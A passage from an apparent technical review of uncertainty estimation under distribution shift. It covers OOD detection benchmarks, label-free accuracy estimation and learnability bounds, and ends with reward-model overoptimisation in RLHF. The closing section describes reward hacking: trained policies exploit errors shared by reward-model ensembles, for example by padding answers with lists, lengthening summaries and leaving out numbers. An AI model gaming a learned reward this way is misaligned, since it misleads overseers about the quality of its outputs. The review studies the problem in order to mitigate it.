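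The ensemble's lead was 0.041 for far detection but only 0.006 for near detection. The credal methods did best on near images. Credal relative likelihood, which keeps the models that fit the training data nearly as well as the best one, reached 0.806. Evidential and posterior networks scored below the single network in every column, and the posterior network was barely better than chance at detection. This fits the theoretical objection that a network cannot learn from labels how wide its second-order distribution should be.

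Temperature scaling closed more than half the gap to the deep ensemble in far out-of-distribution detection, without a second model or any new information about unfamiliar inputs. It divides the class scores by a constant. With many classes, this changes how the inputs rank as well as how confident the predictions are. A higher detection score is therefore weak evidence that a method represents ignorance better.

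Deep deterministic uncertainty fits a density to the features of one network, and Hofman and colleagues recommend it when training time is short. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly better than the deep ensemble at detecting images far from the training data (0.935 against 0.928). On ImageNet, it was much worse than the plain network at detecting unfamiliar images close to the training data, so the recommendation holds only if unfamiliar inputs are quite unlike the training data. Credal Bayesian networks were among the best methods on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 they only matched a single network at detecting unfamiliar images close to the training data.

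The choice of uncertainty measure also affected the results, as it did when Wang and colleagues compared sets with distributions. Hofman and colleagues kept the same models but replaced mutual information with a measure based on the chance of a wrong label. On textures, AUROC fell from 0.825 to 0.762 for the deep ensemble and from 0.752 to 0.475 for a distance-aware SNGP network. The new measure is exactly zero whenever all the predictions give the same class the highest probability, which happens for most inputs, familiar or not. For selective prediction, the choice of measure mattered little for most methods.

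### Do the sets contain the truth?

A credal set can rank inputs well and still exclude the correct distribution. Hofman and colleagues tested this with images that several people had labelled, treating the shares of their votes as the true class probabilities. One dataset contains microscope images of mouse bone, with three classes and about 15 votes per image. The interval sets from three credal methods contained the vote shares for only 2.9% to 4.5% of these images. The intervals averaged 0.12 to 0.16 in width.

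Some of this failure comes from sampling noise in the votes. If the true share of a class is one half, the share among 15 voters has a standard deviation of 0.13, about the width of the intervals, so even a correctly centred interval would often miss the observed share. But noise does not explain all of the error, because the averaged predictions were about 0.22 from the vote shares in total variation, and noise alone would produce an average distance of about 0.15 even if voters were equally likely to choose each of the three classes.

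On a small collection of brain and body scans graded for quality, one method covered the vote shares 83% of the time, but its intervals had an average width of 0.67, which is too wide to be very informative about a question with two possible answers. The other two methods covered the shares 23% and 27% of the time, with intervals about 0.13 wide. None of these tests involved a shift. The problem may be worse under corruption, since Löhr and colleagues found that existing sets barely widened on damaged blood-cell images as accuracy fell.

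The same votes allow a stricter test of conformal prediction, image by image. On the mouse bone images, prediction sets with a target of 90% contained about 90% of the sampled labels overall. But the set held at least 90% of an image's votes for only 74% to 79% of the images, depending on the scoring rule. The sets for the remaining images were too small, and the overall figure still reached about 90% because other sets held more than 90% of their image's votes.

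### Gaps in the test designs

Researchers often use artificial damage because it is easy to apply and leaves the correct label known, but it tests only the kinds of damage that someone thought to include. Real data sets have other problems. Seligmann and colleagues tried a seventh WILDS task, Camelyon17, and found that much of the drop in performance came from batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values, rather than from the new data. A ranking of methods on that task would partly have measured how each one coped with this step.

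Researchers cannot directly measure how much a model has left to learn about an input, so they use detection tests as a proxy. The results depend on which unfamiliar images are chosen. Some older test collections contained objects from ImageNet's own classes, which a good detector should have accepted as familiar. The researchers who built NINCO, one of the near collections, checked all 5,879 of its images by hand to avoid this. The labels "near" and "far" are only a rough guide to difficulty. The deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.849 on NINCO, higher than on either far collection.

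Active learning comes closer to the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more knowledge would reduce. Labelling the inputs where it is highest should therefore improve the model quickly. Hofman and colleagues tested this on synthetic tabular data with five classes, averaging accuracy over successive rounds of labelling. A deep ensemble averaged 78.3% when the inputs with the highest mutual information were labelled, and 85.7% when those with the highest total uncertainty were. A single network did better than both, at 87.5%, with inputs chosen at random. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble beat the single network, but mostly because it predicted better whichever images it learned from. The researchers note that the problem may be the estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the idea of labelling where it is highest.

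Most of these comparisons test covariate shift or unseen classes and leave out changes in the relation between input and outcome. A small demonstration in the *probly* study is an exception. It uses a simulated stream of loan applications and a forest of ten decision trees that updates after every outcome. In one run, the applicants changed abruptly from people aged 40 or over with salaries of at least $75,000 to younger people who earned less, while the approval rule stayed the same. Epistemic uncertainty rose briefly and then subsided. When the same change was spread gradually over 1,000 applications, epistemic uncertainty hardly rose.

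In two other runs, the applicants stayed the same but the rule changed. In one, the forest never fully learned the new rule, and its uncertainty rose substantially. In the other, the new rule was simple, and the epistemic uncertainty fell to zero. The forest received the correct answer right after each prediction, so contradictory outcomes could produce disagreement among its trees. A bank that waits years to learn who defaults would not get this signal from the applications alone.

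### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau proposes checking the spread of predictions against outcomes instead of using detection as a proxy. A two-class model is epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs given the same second-order distribution, the frequency of the outcome equals the mean of that distribution.

Suppose the two networks in an ensemble both predict a probability of 0.5 on one group of inputs, but predict 0.1 and 0.9 on another group of the same size. The mean prediction is 0.5 in both groups. If the outcome occurs 30% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second, its overall frequency is 50%, so the ensemble is calibrated in the ordinary sense. It is not epistemically calibrated, because that requires a frequency of 50% in each group separately.

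An equivalent condition uses the variance. For a second-order distribution with mean m, and an outcome that occurs with frequency f among the inputs that receive it,

average squared distance of the predictions from f = variance of the predictions + (f − m)²

In the second group, the predictions 0.1 and 0.9 have a variance of 0.16, but their average squared distance from 0.7 is 0.20. These are equal only when f = m. Hoarau uses the gap between them to define an expected epistemic calibration error and proves that it converges to the true error as data accumulate. Hoarau also reports substantial differences between methods with similar predictive performance.

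The criterion detects a real fault, but a model can satisfy it without representing ignorance. A single network has zero spread everywhere, so the criterion reduces to ordinary calibration and any calibrated network satisfies it. In the box of two-headed and two-tailed coins, a forecast of 0.5 satisfies the criterion both with no spread and with all the weight on 0 and 1, although only the second describes the box correctly. Hoarau proves more generally that in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean contains.

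The reason is that f is an average over many inputs, whose own probabilities may differ widely. According to earlier work that Hoarau discusses, epistemic uncertainty consists of the variance of the predictions and a bias, the distance between their average and the true probability for a particular input, and widely used estimates are incomplete because they omit the bias. Hoarau replies that a model can still be trustworthy on average over the inputs to which it gives the same output. This may not hold under new conditions. Epistemic calibration implies ordinary calibration, so any shift that breaks ordinary calibration also breaks epistemic calibration, and detecting this requires labelled outcomes from deployment.

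## What training data alone cannot tell about deployment

Researchers can score methods on a benchmark because they have labels for the shifted data. In deployment the labels usually arrive late or never, so an analyst has only the labelled training data and unlabelled inputs. These don't determine how accurate a model is on the new data, so any method that estimates accuracy from them has to assume something about how the data have changed.

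### Identical inputs, different accuracy

Suppose an outcome y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A single input x equals 1 in 90% of cases where y = 1 and in 30% of cases where y = 0. A classifier that predicts y = x is right 80% of the time. In training, x = 1 in 60% of cases, but in deployment x = 1 in 90% of cases.

Under covariate shift, the outcome probabilities for each input stay the same. The classifier is right for 75% of inputs with x = 1 and 87.5% of inputs with x = 0, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 87.5% = 76.25%. Under label shift, x can equal 1 in 90% of cases only if y always equals 1, in which case the classifier's accuracy is 90%.

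| | Accuracy of predicting y = x | Accuracy of always predicting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 50% |
| Deployment, covariate shift | 76.25% | 68.75% |
| Deployment, label shift | 90% | 100% |

The unlabelled data are the same in both deployment cases, so any method that uses only those data must give the same estimate in both. That estimate will be wrong by at least 6.9 percentage points in one of them. Such a method also can't determine which of the two classifiers is better.

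Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that knowing the whole training distribution and the exact frequency of every deployment input is not enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment. This also requires assumptions about the shift that determine the probability of each outcome given the input. With two classes, this is because the accuracies of two classifiers that differ at only one input differ by that input's frequency times the difference between its two outcome probabilities. Anyone who knew every classifier's accuracy could therefore work out those probabilities.

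Unlabelled deployment data can sometimes rule out an assumption about the shift. If x equalled 1 in 95% of deployment cases, pure label shift would be impossible, because x would equal 1 in only 90% of cases even if y were always 1. This would not show which other kind of shift had occurred.

Later work has extended this result, both with and without restrictions on the shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies it to prediction sets meant to cover every class. If the shift is unrestricted, more unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of the input distribution but do not determine which labels go with the inputs. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) shows that under covariate shift, with some further assumptions, deployment error is identifiable even if the training labels are incomplete, as when a bank learns about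 repayment only from applicants it accepted. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) gives a similar result for label shift that differs between groups.

### What a set of models would have to contain

With enough training data, a flexible ensemble, a Bayesian posterior and a credal set would all converge on a probability of 0.75 for y = 1 when x = 1, with almost no spread, and would imply an accuracy of about 76% in deployment. Both figures are correct under covariate shift, but under label shift the correct probability is 1, which would no longer be plausible under any of the three.

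Every representation of uncertainty must include a plausible model that is right in deployment, and the training data cannot guarantee that it does. The model class may be misspecified and contain no such model, or training may rule it out. Including every distribution compatible with the data would avoid the problem, but the classifier's accuracy could then be anything from 0 to 100%. The analyst therefore has to exclude some possibilities for reasons that don't come from the training data.

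Concept shift is the worst case when the distribution of inputs stays the same. Suppose x still equals 1 in 60% of deployment cases, but the probabilities of the two outcomes have swapped for each input. Accuracy falls from 80% to 20%. The inputs look the same as before, as the bank's loan applications did, so no amount of unlabelled data can reveal the change.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

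Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical way to estimate accuracy in deployment, called average thresholded confidence (ATC). If a network is right on 80% of held-out familiar images, ATC finds the confidence level that 80% of those images exceed. If 65% of the deployment images exceed that level, the estimated accuracy is 65%. This assumes that the share of images above the threshold still matches the network's accuracy after the shift.

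ATC was tested on image and text data, using negative entropy as the confidence score on networks first calibrated with temperature scaling. On newly collected or redrawn versions of ImageNet, its accuracy estimates were off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 for averaging the network's confidence. The errors were much larger on BREEDS, which groups ImageNet's classes into broader categories and can test a network on subtypes absent from its training data. With such new subtypes, ATC's average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points across four data sets, though it was still more accurate than the other methods tested.

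In a simplified model, one feature always indicates the class, and a second, misleading feature matches the class only some of the time. ATC's threshold gives a correct estimate of accuracy however often the misleading feature matches the class in deployment. But if the reliable feature's values move closer to the boundary between the classes, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

### Agreement between networks

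Another approach uses several networks. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes earlier findings that when two networks with the same architecture are trained on the same data from different random starts, they agree on inputs like the training data about as often as each is right.

Calibration can explain why an ensemble's error rate sometimes matches the rate at which its members disagree. Suppose there are two classes, and on some group of inputs 80% of the members vote for class A, which is correct 80% of the time. A randomly chosen member is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and two randomly chosen members disagree with the same probability. If the votes stay the same after a shift but A is correct only 60% of the time, the error rises to 0.44 while the disagreement remains 0.32.

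In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 kinds of shift. For many shifts, the networks' accuracies on familiar and shifted data lay close to a straight line after a probit transform, which converts each percentage to the corresponding point on a standard Gaussian. In those cases, the agreement between pairs of networks also followed a line, with almost the same slope and intercept. An analyst can fit the agreement line without deployment labels and use it to predict accuracy, and the method doesn't require calibration.

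For CIFAR-10.1, the newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on familiar images has a probit value of 1.645, which the line maps to 1.205, a predicted accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.9%.

In the main comparison, a refined version of the method had average errors between 0.3 and 3.9 points on the eight shifts where accuracy and agreement each followed a clear line. Snapshots from a single training run also gave fairly good estimates, so the method doesn't require a large collection of networks. On the Camelyon17 tissue images and on wildlife-camera photographs, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line, and the errors were about 5 points. The analyst can see this failure in advance, because checking whether agreement follows a line takes no labels.

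Passing that check doesn't guarantee a correct estimate. If the outcomes have shifted but the inputs haven't, every pair of networks agrees exactly as often as before. The agreement line is then perfectly straight, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and it predicts no loss of accuracy. Baek and colleagues don't claim that the pattern is universal, and they found matching lines only for neural networks, not for random forests or several other kinds of model. The 2024 survey also concludes that neither line holds under every kind of shift.

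Agreement may still rank models by accuracy when it can't give their accuracy directly. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that calibration failed on artistic versions of ImageNet's objects and on cell images from new laboratory batches. The rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was still 0.926 on the artistic images and, despite much worse calibration, 0.979 on the cell images. Such a ranking would help someone choose between models, but not decide whether the best one is good enough to use.

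### A critic that looks for disagreement

An average error of a few points can hide large overestimates of accuracy on particular shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore sought an upper bound on a classifier's error. Their method trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on training inputs and disagree with it on deployment inputs. The difference between the two rates is the disagreement discrepancy:

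discrepancy = disagreement in deployment − disagreement in training

If the critic were always correct, this would be exactly the increase in the first classifier's error. The method assumes that the true increase is no larger than the discrepancy of the critic it finds. This is plausible because the critic is trained to make the gap large, whereas the true outcomes don't depend on the classifier. Under the assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

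deployment error ≤ training error + discrepancy + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / 2nm)

where n and m are the numbers of held-out training and deployment inputs. Suppose the classifier has a training error of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of training inputs and 30% of deployment inputs. With 5,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.01, the bound is 10% + 26% + 4.8% = 40.8%.

In the earlier example, the critic with the largest discrepancy always predicts 0. It disagrees with the classifier when x = 1, which happens in 60% of training cases and 90% of deployment cases, so its discrepancy is 30 percentage points. Leaving out sampling error, the bound is the 20% training error plus this discrepancy, or 50%. This covers the true error under covariate shift (23.75%) and under label shift (10%), but the bound would fail if y became the opposite of x, because the error would then be 100%. If the inputs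 don't change, every critic has a discrepancy of zero and the bound stays at the training error, however the outcomes change.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks, using linear critics that took the first network's class scores as input. For ordinary training and some methods that adapt to deployment inputs, the true error was at or below the bound in 98.9% of cases. ATC's estimates were at least as high as the true error in only 30%. But because the bound was more cautious, its average gap from the true error was larger, at 15 points compared with 6.7 for ATC.

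Coverage fell to 75% for networks trained to make training and deployment inputs indistinguishable in their features. Rosenfeld and Garg expected this failure, because such training also makes it hard for a critic to behave differently on the two kinds of input. Giving the critic the full set of features restored coverage to 100%, with an average gap of 19 points. These rates were measured on the benchmarks, and the assumption may fail more often under a new kind of shift.

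### Where all consistent models agree

A stronger assumption can guarantee that individual predictions are correct. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) assumes that one classifier in a known class is correct on every input, in both training and deployment. The learner keeps every classifier in the class that fits all the training data, predicts only where they all agree, and otherwise abstains. The correct classifier is among those it keeps, so every prediction it makes is correct. The guarantee holds for any change in the inputs, even if no deployment input resembles a training input.

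Suppose the outcome is 0 below some unknown threshold and 1 above it. In the training data, the outcome is 0 at x = 2 and at every smaller input, and 1 at x = 3 and at every larger input. Every threshold that fits lies between 2 and 3, so the prediction at x = 1,000 must be 1. Now suppose the outcome is instead 1 only within some unknown interval, and the largest training input is 6. Some intervals that fit the data reach 1,000 and others end before it, so the learner has to abstain there. If the outcome could be any function of x, no prediction outside the training inputs would be guaranteed.

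Balcan and colleagues use a disagreement coefficient, Θ, to measure how much of the deployment distribution the guarantee covers. It compares the share of deployment inputs on which classifiers disagree with the training error of those classifiers. With enough training data, the learner makes guaranteed predictions on at least a fraction 1 − Θε − δ of deployment inputs on average, where ε and δ are small numbers that determine how much data it needs.

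For example, suppose training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the true threshold is 0.5. If deployment inputs have the same distribution, Θ is 2. If they are instead spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, Θ is 10, because more of them are near the threshold. With ε = 0.01, the guaranteed shares are 98% and 90%, less δ. So under a shift, the classifier can remain correct on most inputs even though the guaranteed share falls.

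Requiring agreement among all classifiers that fit the training data differs from trusting an ensemble whenever its members agree, because an ensemble of five networks is a tiny sample of those classifiers. Balcan and colleagues extend the theory to classes in which no classifier fits perfectly, by keeping every classifier whose training error is below a chosen limit. They leave open how to do the calculation efficiently for neural networks.

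### When a detector can learn what is unfamiliar

An analyst who settles for detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer on them still needs assumptions, because the detector learns only from familiar examples. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if one algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as it receives more familiar data. The rate of improvement must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. They proved that detection isn't learnable if all pairs are allowed.

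Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose a certain image makes up 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of deployment inputs are unfamiliar, most copies of that image come from the familiar source, and the detector should accept them. If half of deployment inputs are unfamiliar, most copies come from the unfamiliar source, and the detector should flag them. The training data don't show what share of deployment inputs will be unfamiliar.

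Out-of-distribution detection can be unlearnable even when the training and out-of-distribution data don't overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for many classes of detector with finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points a class can label in every possible way. Common neural networks have finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable over all non-overlapping pairs of distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but this offers little practical reassurance because even images as small as CIFAR-10's have 256 to the power 3,072 possibilities.

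Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that OOD detection can be unlearnable even when in-distribution and OOD data don't overlap, any detector is allowed, and the amount of data has no fixed limit. Any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many pairs of distributions, and no single detector works for all of them.

They also identified assumptions that make detection learnable. One is that every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from the region of familiar ones. The detector can then accept every input within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. If the distance is 1 and the training examples are at 2, 3.5 and 6, it accepts inputs from 1 to 4.5 and from 5 to 7. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill the gaps. If the familiar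 region also has a limited size, the analyst can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough. Detection is also learnable when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap and at least one has a sufficiently smooth density.

These results may explain why detectors do well on some benchmarks where the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images. But training data alone cannot guarantee the required distance between them. That distance must also hold in the features the detector uses, where feature collapse can reduce it to zero.

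### The value of deployment labels

A random sample of labelled deployment cases supports an accuracy estimate without any assumption about the kind of shift. By Hoeffding's inequality, which also supplies the sampling term in Rosenfeld and Garg's bound, the accuracy on k labelled cases is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2k)

of the true accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, the margin is 13.6 points with 100 labels and 6.8 points with 400. If the classifier is right on 308 of 400 cases, or 77%, the interval runs from 70.2% to 83.8%. That rules out the 90% accuracy implied by label shift in the earlier example, which no number of unlabelled inputs could do.

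An analyst who has already narrowed the possibilities to those two shifts needs far fewer labels. Under label shift every outcome would be 1, so a single 0 would rule it out. Under covariate shift 31% of outcomes would be 0, so ten labelled cases would have a 98% chance of including at least one. Ten labels would also usually reveal the concept shift that cut accuracy from 80% to 20% without changing the inputs. The chance that at most five of the ten predictions are right is 99% after that shift, but would be 3% if accuracy were still 80%.

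When the shift is unusual, a small labeled sample can estimate a model's accuracy better than a label-free method. With 100 random labels, the estimate is off by at most about 4 points on average, which is less than the average error of ATC, a label-free method, on any of the four BREEDS data sets with new subtypes. On the ImageNet variants, ATC was off by only 0.8 points, and an analyst would need about 2,100 labels to match that for a model with 70% accuracy.

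Showing that failures are rare takes more labelled cases than finding that they are common. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, an analyst needs about 300 labelled cases with no errors. The result applies only to the population and period the sample came from.

The sample must be random, which can be difficult when outcomes take time to appear. A bank knows that a loan has failed as soon as the borrower defaults, but it can't be sure that a loan is sound until the last payment. If it estimates the new default rate using only loans whose outcomes are known, its estimate will be too high.

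## Language models and learned rewards

The shifts discussed so far, such as a snowy winter or a rise in interest rates, came from outside the model. Developers of language models often cause a shift themselves by training a model to produce answers that score well on a learned measure of quality. The better this training works, the further the answers move from the examples used to fit the measure. Ensembles and cautious scoring rules reduce the scoring errors this causes, but they don't correct errors that all members of the ensemble share.

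### How optimisation creates the shift

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to give each answer a score r. The usual Bradley–Terry model converts a difference in scores into a probability:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Developers then adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its answers score highly. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers from it and returns the one with the highest score.

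An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a search for high scores favors both kinds of answer. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains something that adds five undeserved points. Such rare errors would barely affect the results of a test on ordinary answers. But with n = 1,000, there is a 63% chance that the candidates include at least one such answer, and it will probably get the highest score.

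Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its choices. As they optimised against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, they fitted the gold score with

d(α − βd), where d = √KL

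and KL is the divergence of the selected answers from the original policy, at most log n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL of 4, which takes about 150 samples, and returns to its starting value at a KL of 16.

The usual safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting policy. The penalty limits the shift but doesn't correct the reward model, and also holds back real improvements. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier research often took the reward model as given, without asking how much divergence the preference data could support.

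### Cautious ways to combine scores

A developer with several reward models can mark down answers on which the models disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for combining the models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The table applies these rules to three answers, each scored by three models, with λ = 0.5.

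| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 1.97 | 1.9 | 1.97 |
| Second | 5.0, 4.8, 0.5 | 3.43 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Third | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If only the first two answers are available, the mean selects the second and the other two rules select the first. The first is the right choice if two models overrate the second answer, but not if the third model underrates it. The penalized rule's choice also depends on λ. It selects the second answer at λ = 0.1 and switches to the first at about 0.34. If every score doubled, it would switch at about 0.17, so a penalty tuned for one set of reward models may not suit another.

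All three rules select the third answer when it is available. If its true quality is 1 and all three models overrate it by the same amount, no way of combining their scores can reveal the error.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single formula:

cautious score = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

The expectation is over the plausible rewards for an answer, which here are the three models' scores. The formula's value always lies between the minimum and the mean, approaching the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks toward zero. Keeping only the first two terms of its expansion gives the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance. For the second answer, the full formula gives 1.57 at β = 1 and 1.05 at β = 0.5. The two-term approximation gives 1.28 and −0.88, which is lower than any of the three models' scores.

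Taking the minimum also requires the models to share a zero point, which preference data don't determine. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. If the first model's scores in the table were all 10 points lower, they would always be the minimum, and the rule would pick the second answer, which that model scores highest. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

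### Early tests of reward-model ensembles

The first results, reported in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), were discouraging. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned several copies of one pretrained language model to judge summaries. Each copy had its own randomly initialized last layer and trained on a random half of the comparisons. They then used disagreement among the copies to choose which comparisons people should label. After 4,096 labels, this had worked no better than choosing at random.

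To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of a model whose probabilities they knew. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, so the weakness was in the spread of the members' predictions. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model, though they tested only summarisation.

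Coste and colleagues had more success using ensembles against overoptimisation. They followed Gao's design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and five proxies that differed only in the random initialisation of their last layer and the order of their training data. In some runs they also reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. For best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% without label noise and by up to about 75% with it. Taking the minimum of the proxies' scores or penalising their variance prevented any late decline in the gold score, but taking the mean did not when labels were noisy.

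Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and this larger penalty noticeably reduced performance. In the noisy runs, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. This shows that the policy avoided answers on which the members disagreed, but not that the members were right about the answers it chose instead.

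Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, then fine-tuned each model five times. They compared ensembles whose five members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The 25 fine-tuned models of the largest size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, with a mean of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

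In the next table, the win rate is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the selected answer higher than one from the original policy. The first three rows use reward models with 3 billion parameters. The last two rows show the larger model's average score after reinforcement learning against the smallest reward models, where the ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

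| | Single model | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, best of 64 summaries | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Win rate, best of 32 assistant answers | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Two models pick the same summary out of 64 | n/a | 43% | 26% |
| Summary score, KL weight 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Summary score, KL weight 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

Different pretraining made the members more varied and the ensemble more robust. But when the researchers weakened the KL penalty, the score still fell for even the most varied ensemble of small models, though not for the varied ensembles of larger models. Scores from a separate language model that had not been trained on the preference data showed more overoptimisation than scores from the larger reward model, so evaluating with a model trained on the same data may miss errors that it shares with the ensemble.

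The two 2023 studies disagree about how cautiously to combine an ensemble's rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum was generally worse than taking the mean. On summaries, the minimum had a win rate of 88.3%, compared with 90.0% for the best ensemble. Part of the reason for the disagreement may be that Coste and colleagues searched through far more answers, which gives a policy more chances to exploit one member's mistake. Coste and colleagues also judged quality with the same gold model that had labelled the training data. If that model overrated long answers, their experiment would have counted long answers as good.

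### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found several faults that persisted even when the ensemble members were pretrained differently. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the trained model's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. When the reward was factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The ensemble members rewarded the same habits, so their disagreement was little help in detecting these faults.

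The earlier formula for shared errors already implies that adding members can't remove this part of the error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when a search selects for it. If v is the variance of the ensemble's average error, and the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the best-scoring of K answers is overrated on average by at most

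√(2v log K)

plus any constant error for that prompt. Suppose five judges each have an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, v is 0.2 and the limit for 64 answers is 1.29 points. With a correlation of 0.8 between errors, v is 0.84 and the limit is 2.64. Even infinitely many judges would lower it only to 2.58, while increasing the search to 4,096 answers would raise it to 3.74.

These are upper limits, so actual errors may be smaller. They assume that the same error bound holds for the answers being searched. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the bound holds at every step. The bound may not hold when a policy moves into unfamiliar kinds of answer.

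Afrin and Shihab also prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share, as with the answer that all three models scored 4. An outside reference can reveal the error, but the reference's own errors then look like errors shared by all the judges. They suggest using two references with independent errors, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge, because errors that appear in only one reference cancel out of the covariance between the two sets of measurements.

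*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes reward hacking as a problem of decision-making under misspecification. The problem is M-open because none of the reward models is the true measure of quality. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models that train first on fixed comparisons and then on their own new answers. It argues that more caution in the first stage, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point, can increase reward hacking in the second stage when unfamiliar outputs cause the hacking.

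### What can vary in a large language model

Pretraining several large models is too expensive for most developers, so they usually vary a smaller part of the model or its training. They can, for example, keep the pretrained network fixed and train several last layers, or heads, on its features. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three heads on one network reached gold scores similar to those of three full reward models. But the heads share the same features, so feature collapse affects all of them.

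A second option is to train several adapters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trained matrices to it, which saves parameters in the same way as Toure and Stephens's factorisation. Unlike a new head, an adapter can change the features inside the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

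A Bayesian adapter puts a distribution over these added weights. A developer can train one adapter, then use the Laplace approximation to fit a Gaussian around its trained weights. Each draw from the Gaussian gives a slightly different language model. The distribution covers only changes the adapter can make, so it leaves out uncertainty about what the network learned in pretraining.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several of these methods for reward models. Each method gives an answer a score and a margin of error. If one answer scores 2 ± 0.5 and another 1 ± 0.3, the first leads by between 0.2 and 1.8 points, so the chance that people prefer it is between 55% and 86%. The two score ranges don't overlap, so the comparison counts as confident. Methods rank higher when their confident predictions are right and lower when they are wrong.

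Model size and starting point affected the results more than any other choice. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work would have done better to start from models already tuned to predict rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues instead recommended members with different starting points. The two recommendations can both be right, because *RewardUQ* tests uncertainty on human comparisons rather than on answers that a policy has optimised. Several heads on one well-tuned model may be accurate on those comparisons and still share the errors that a policy would exploit.

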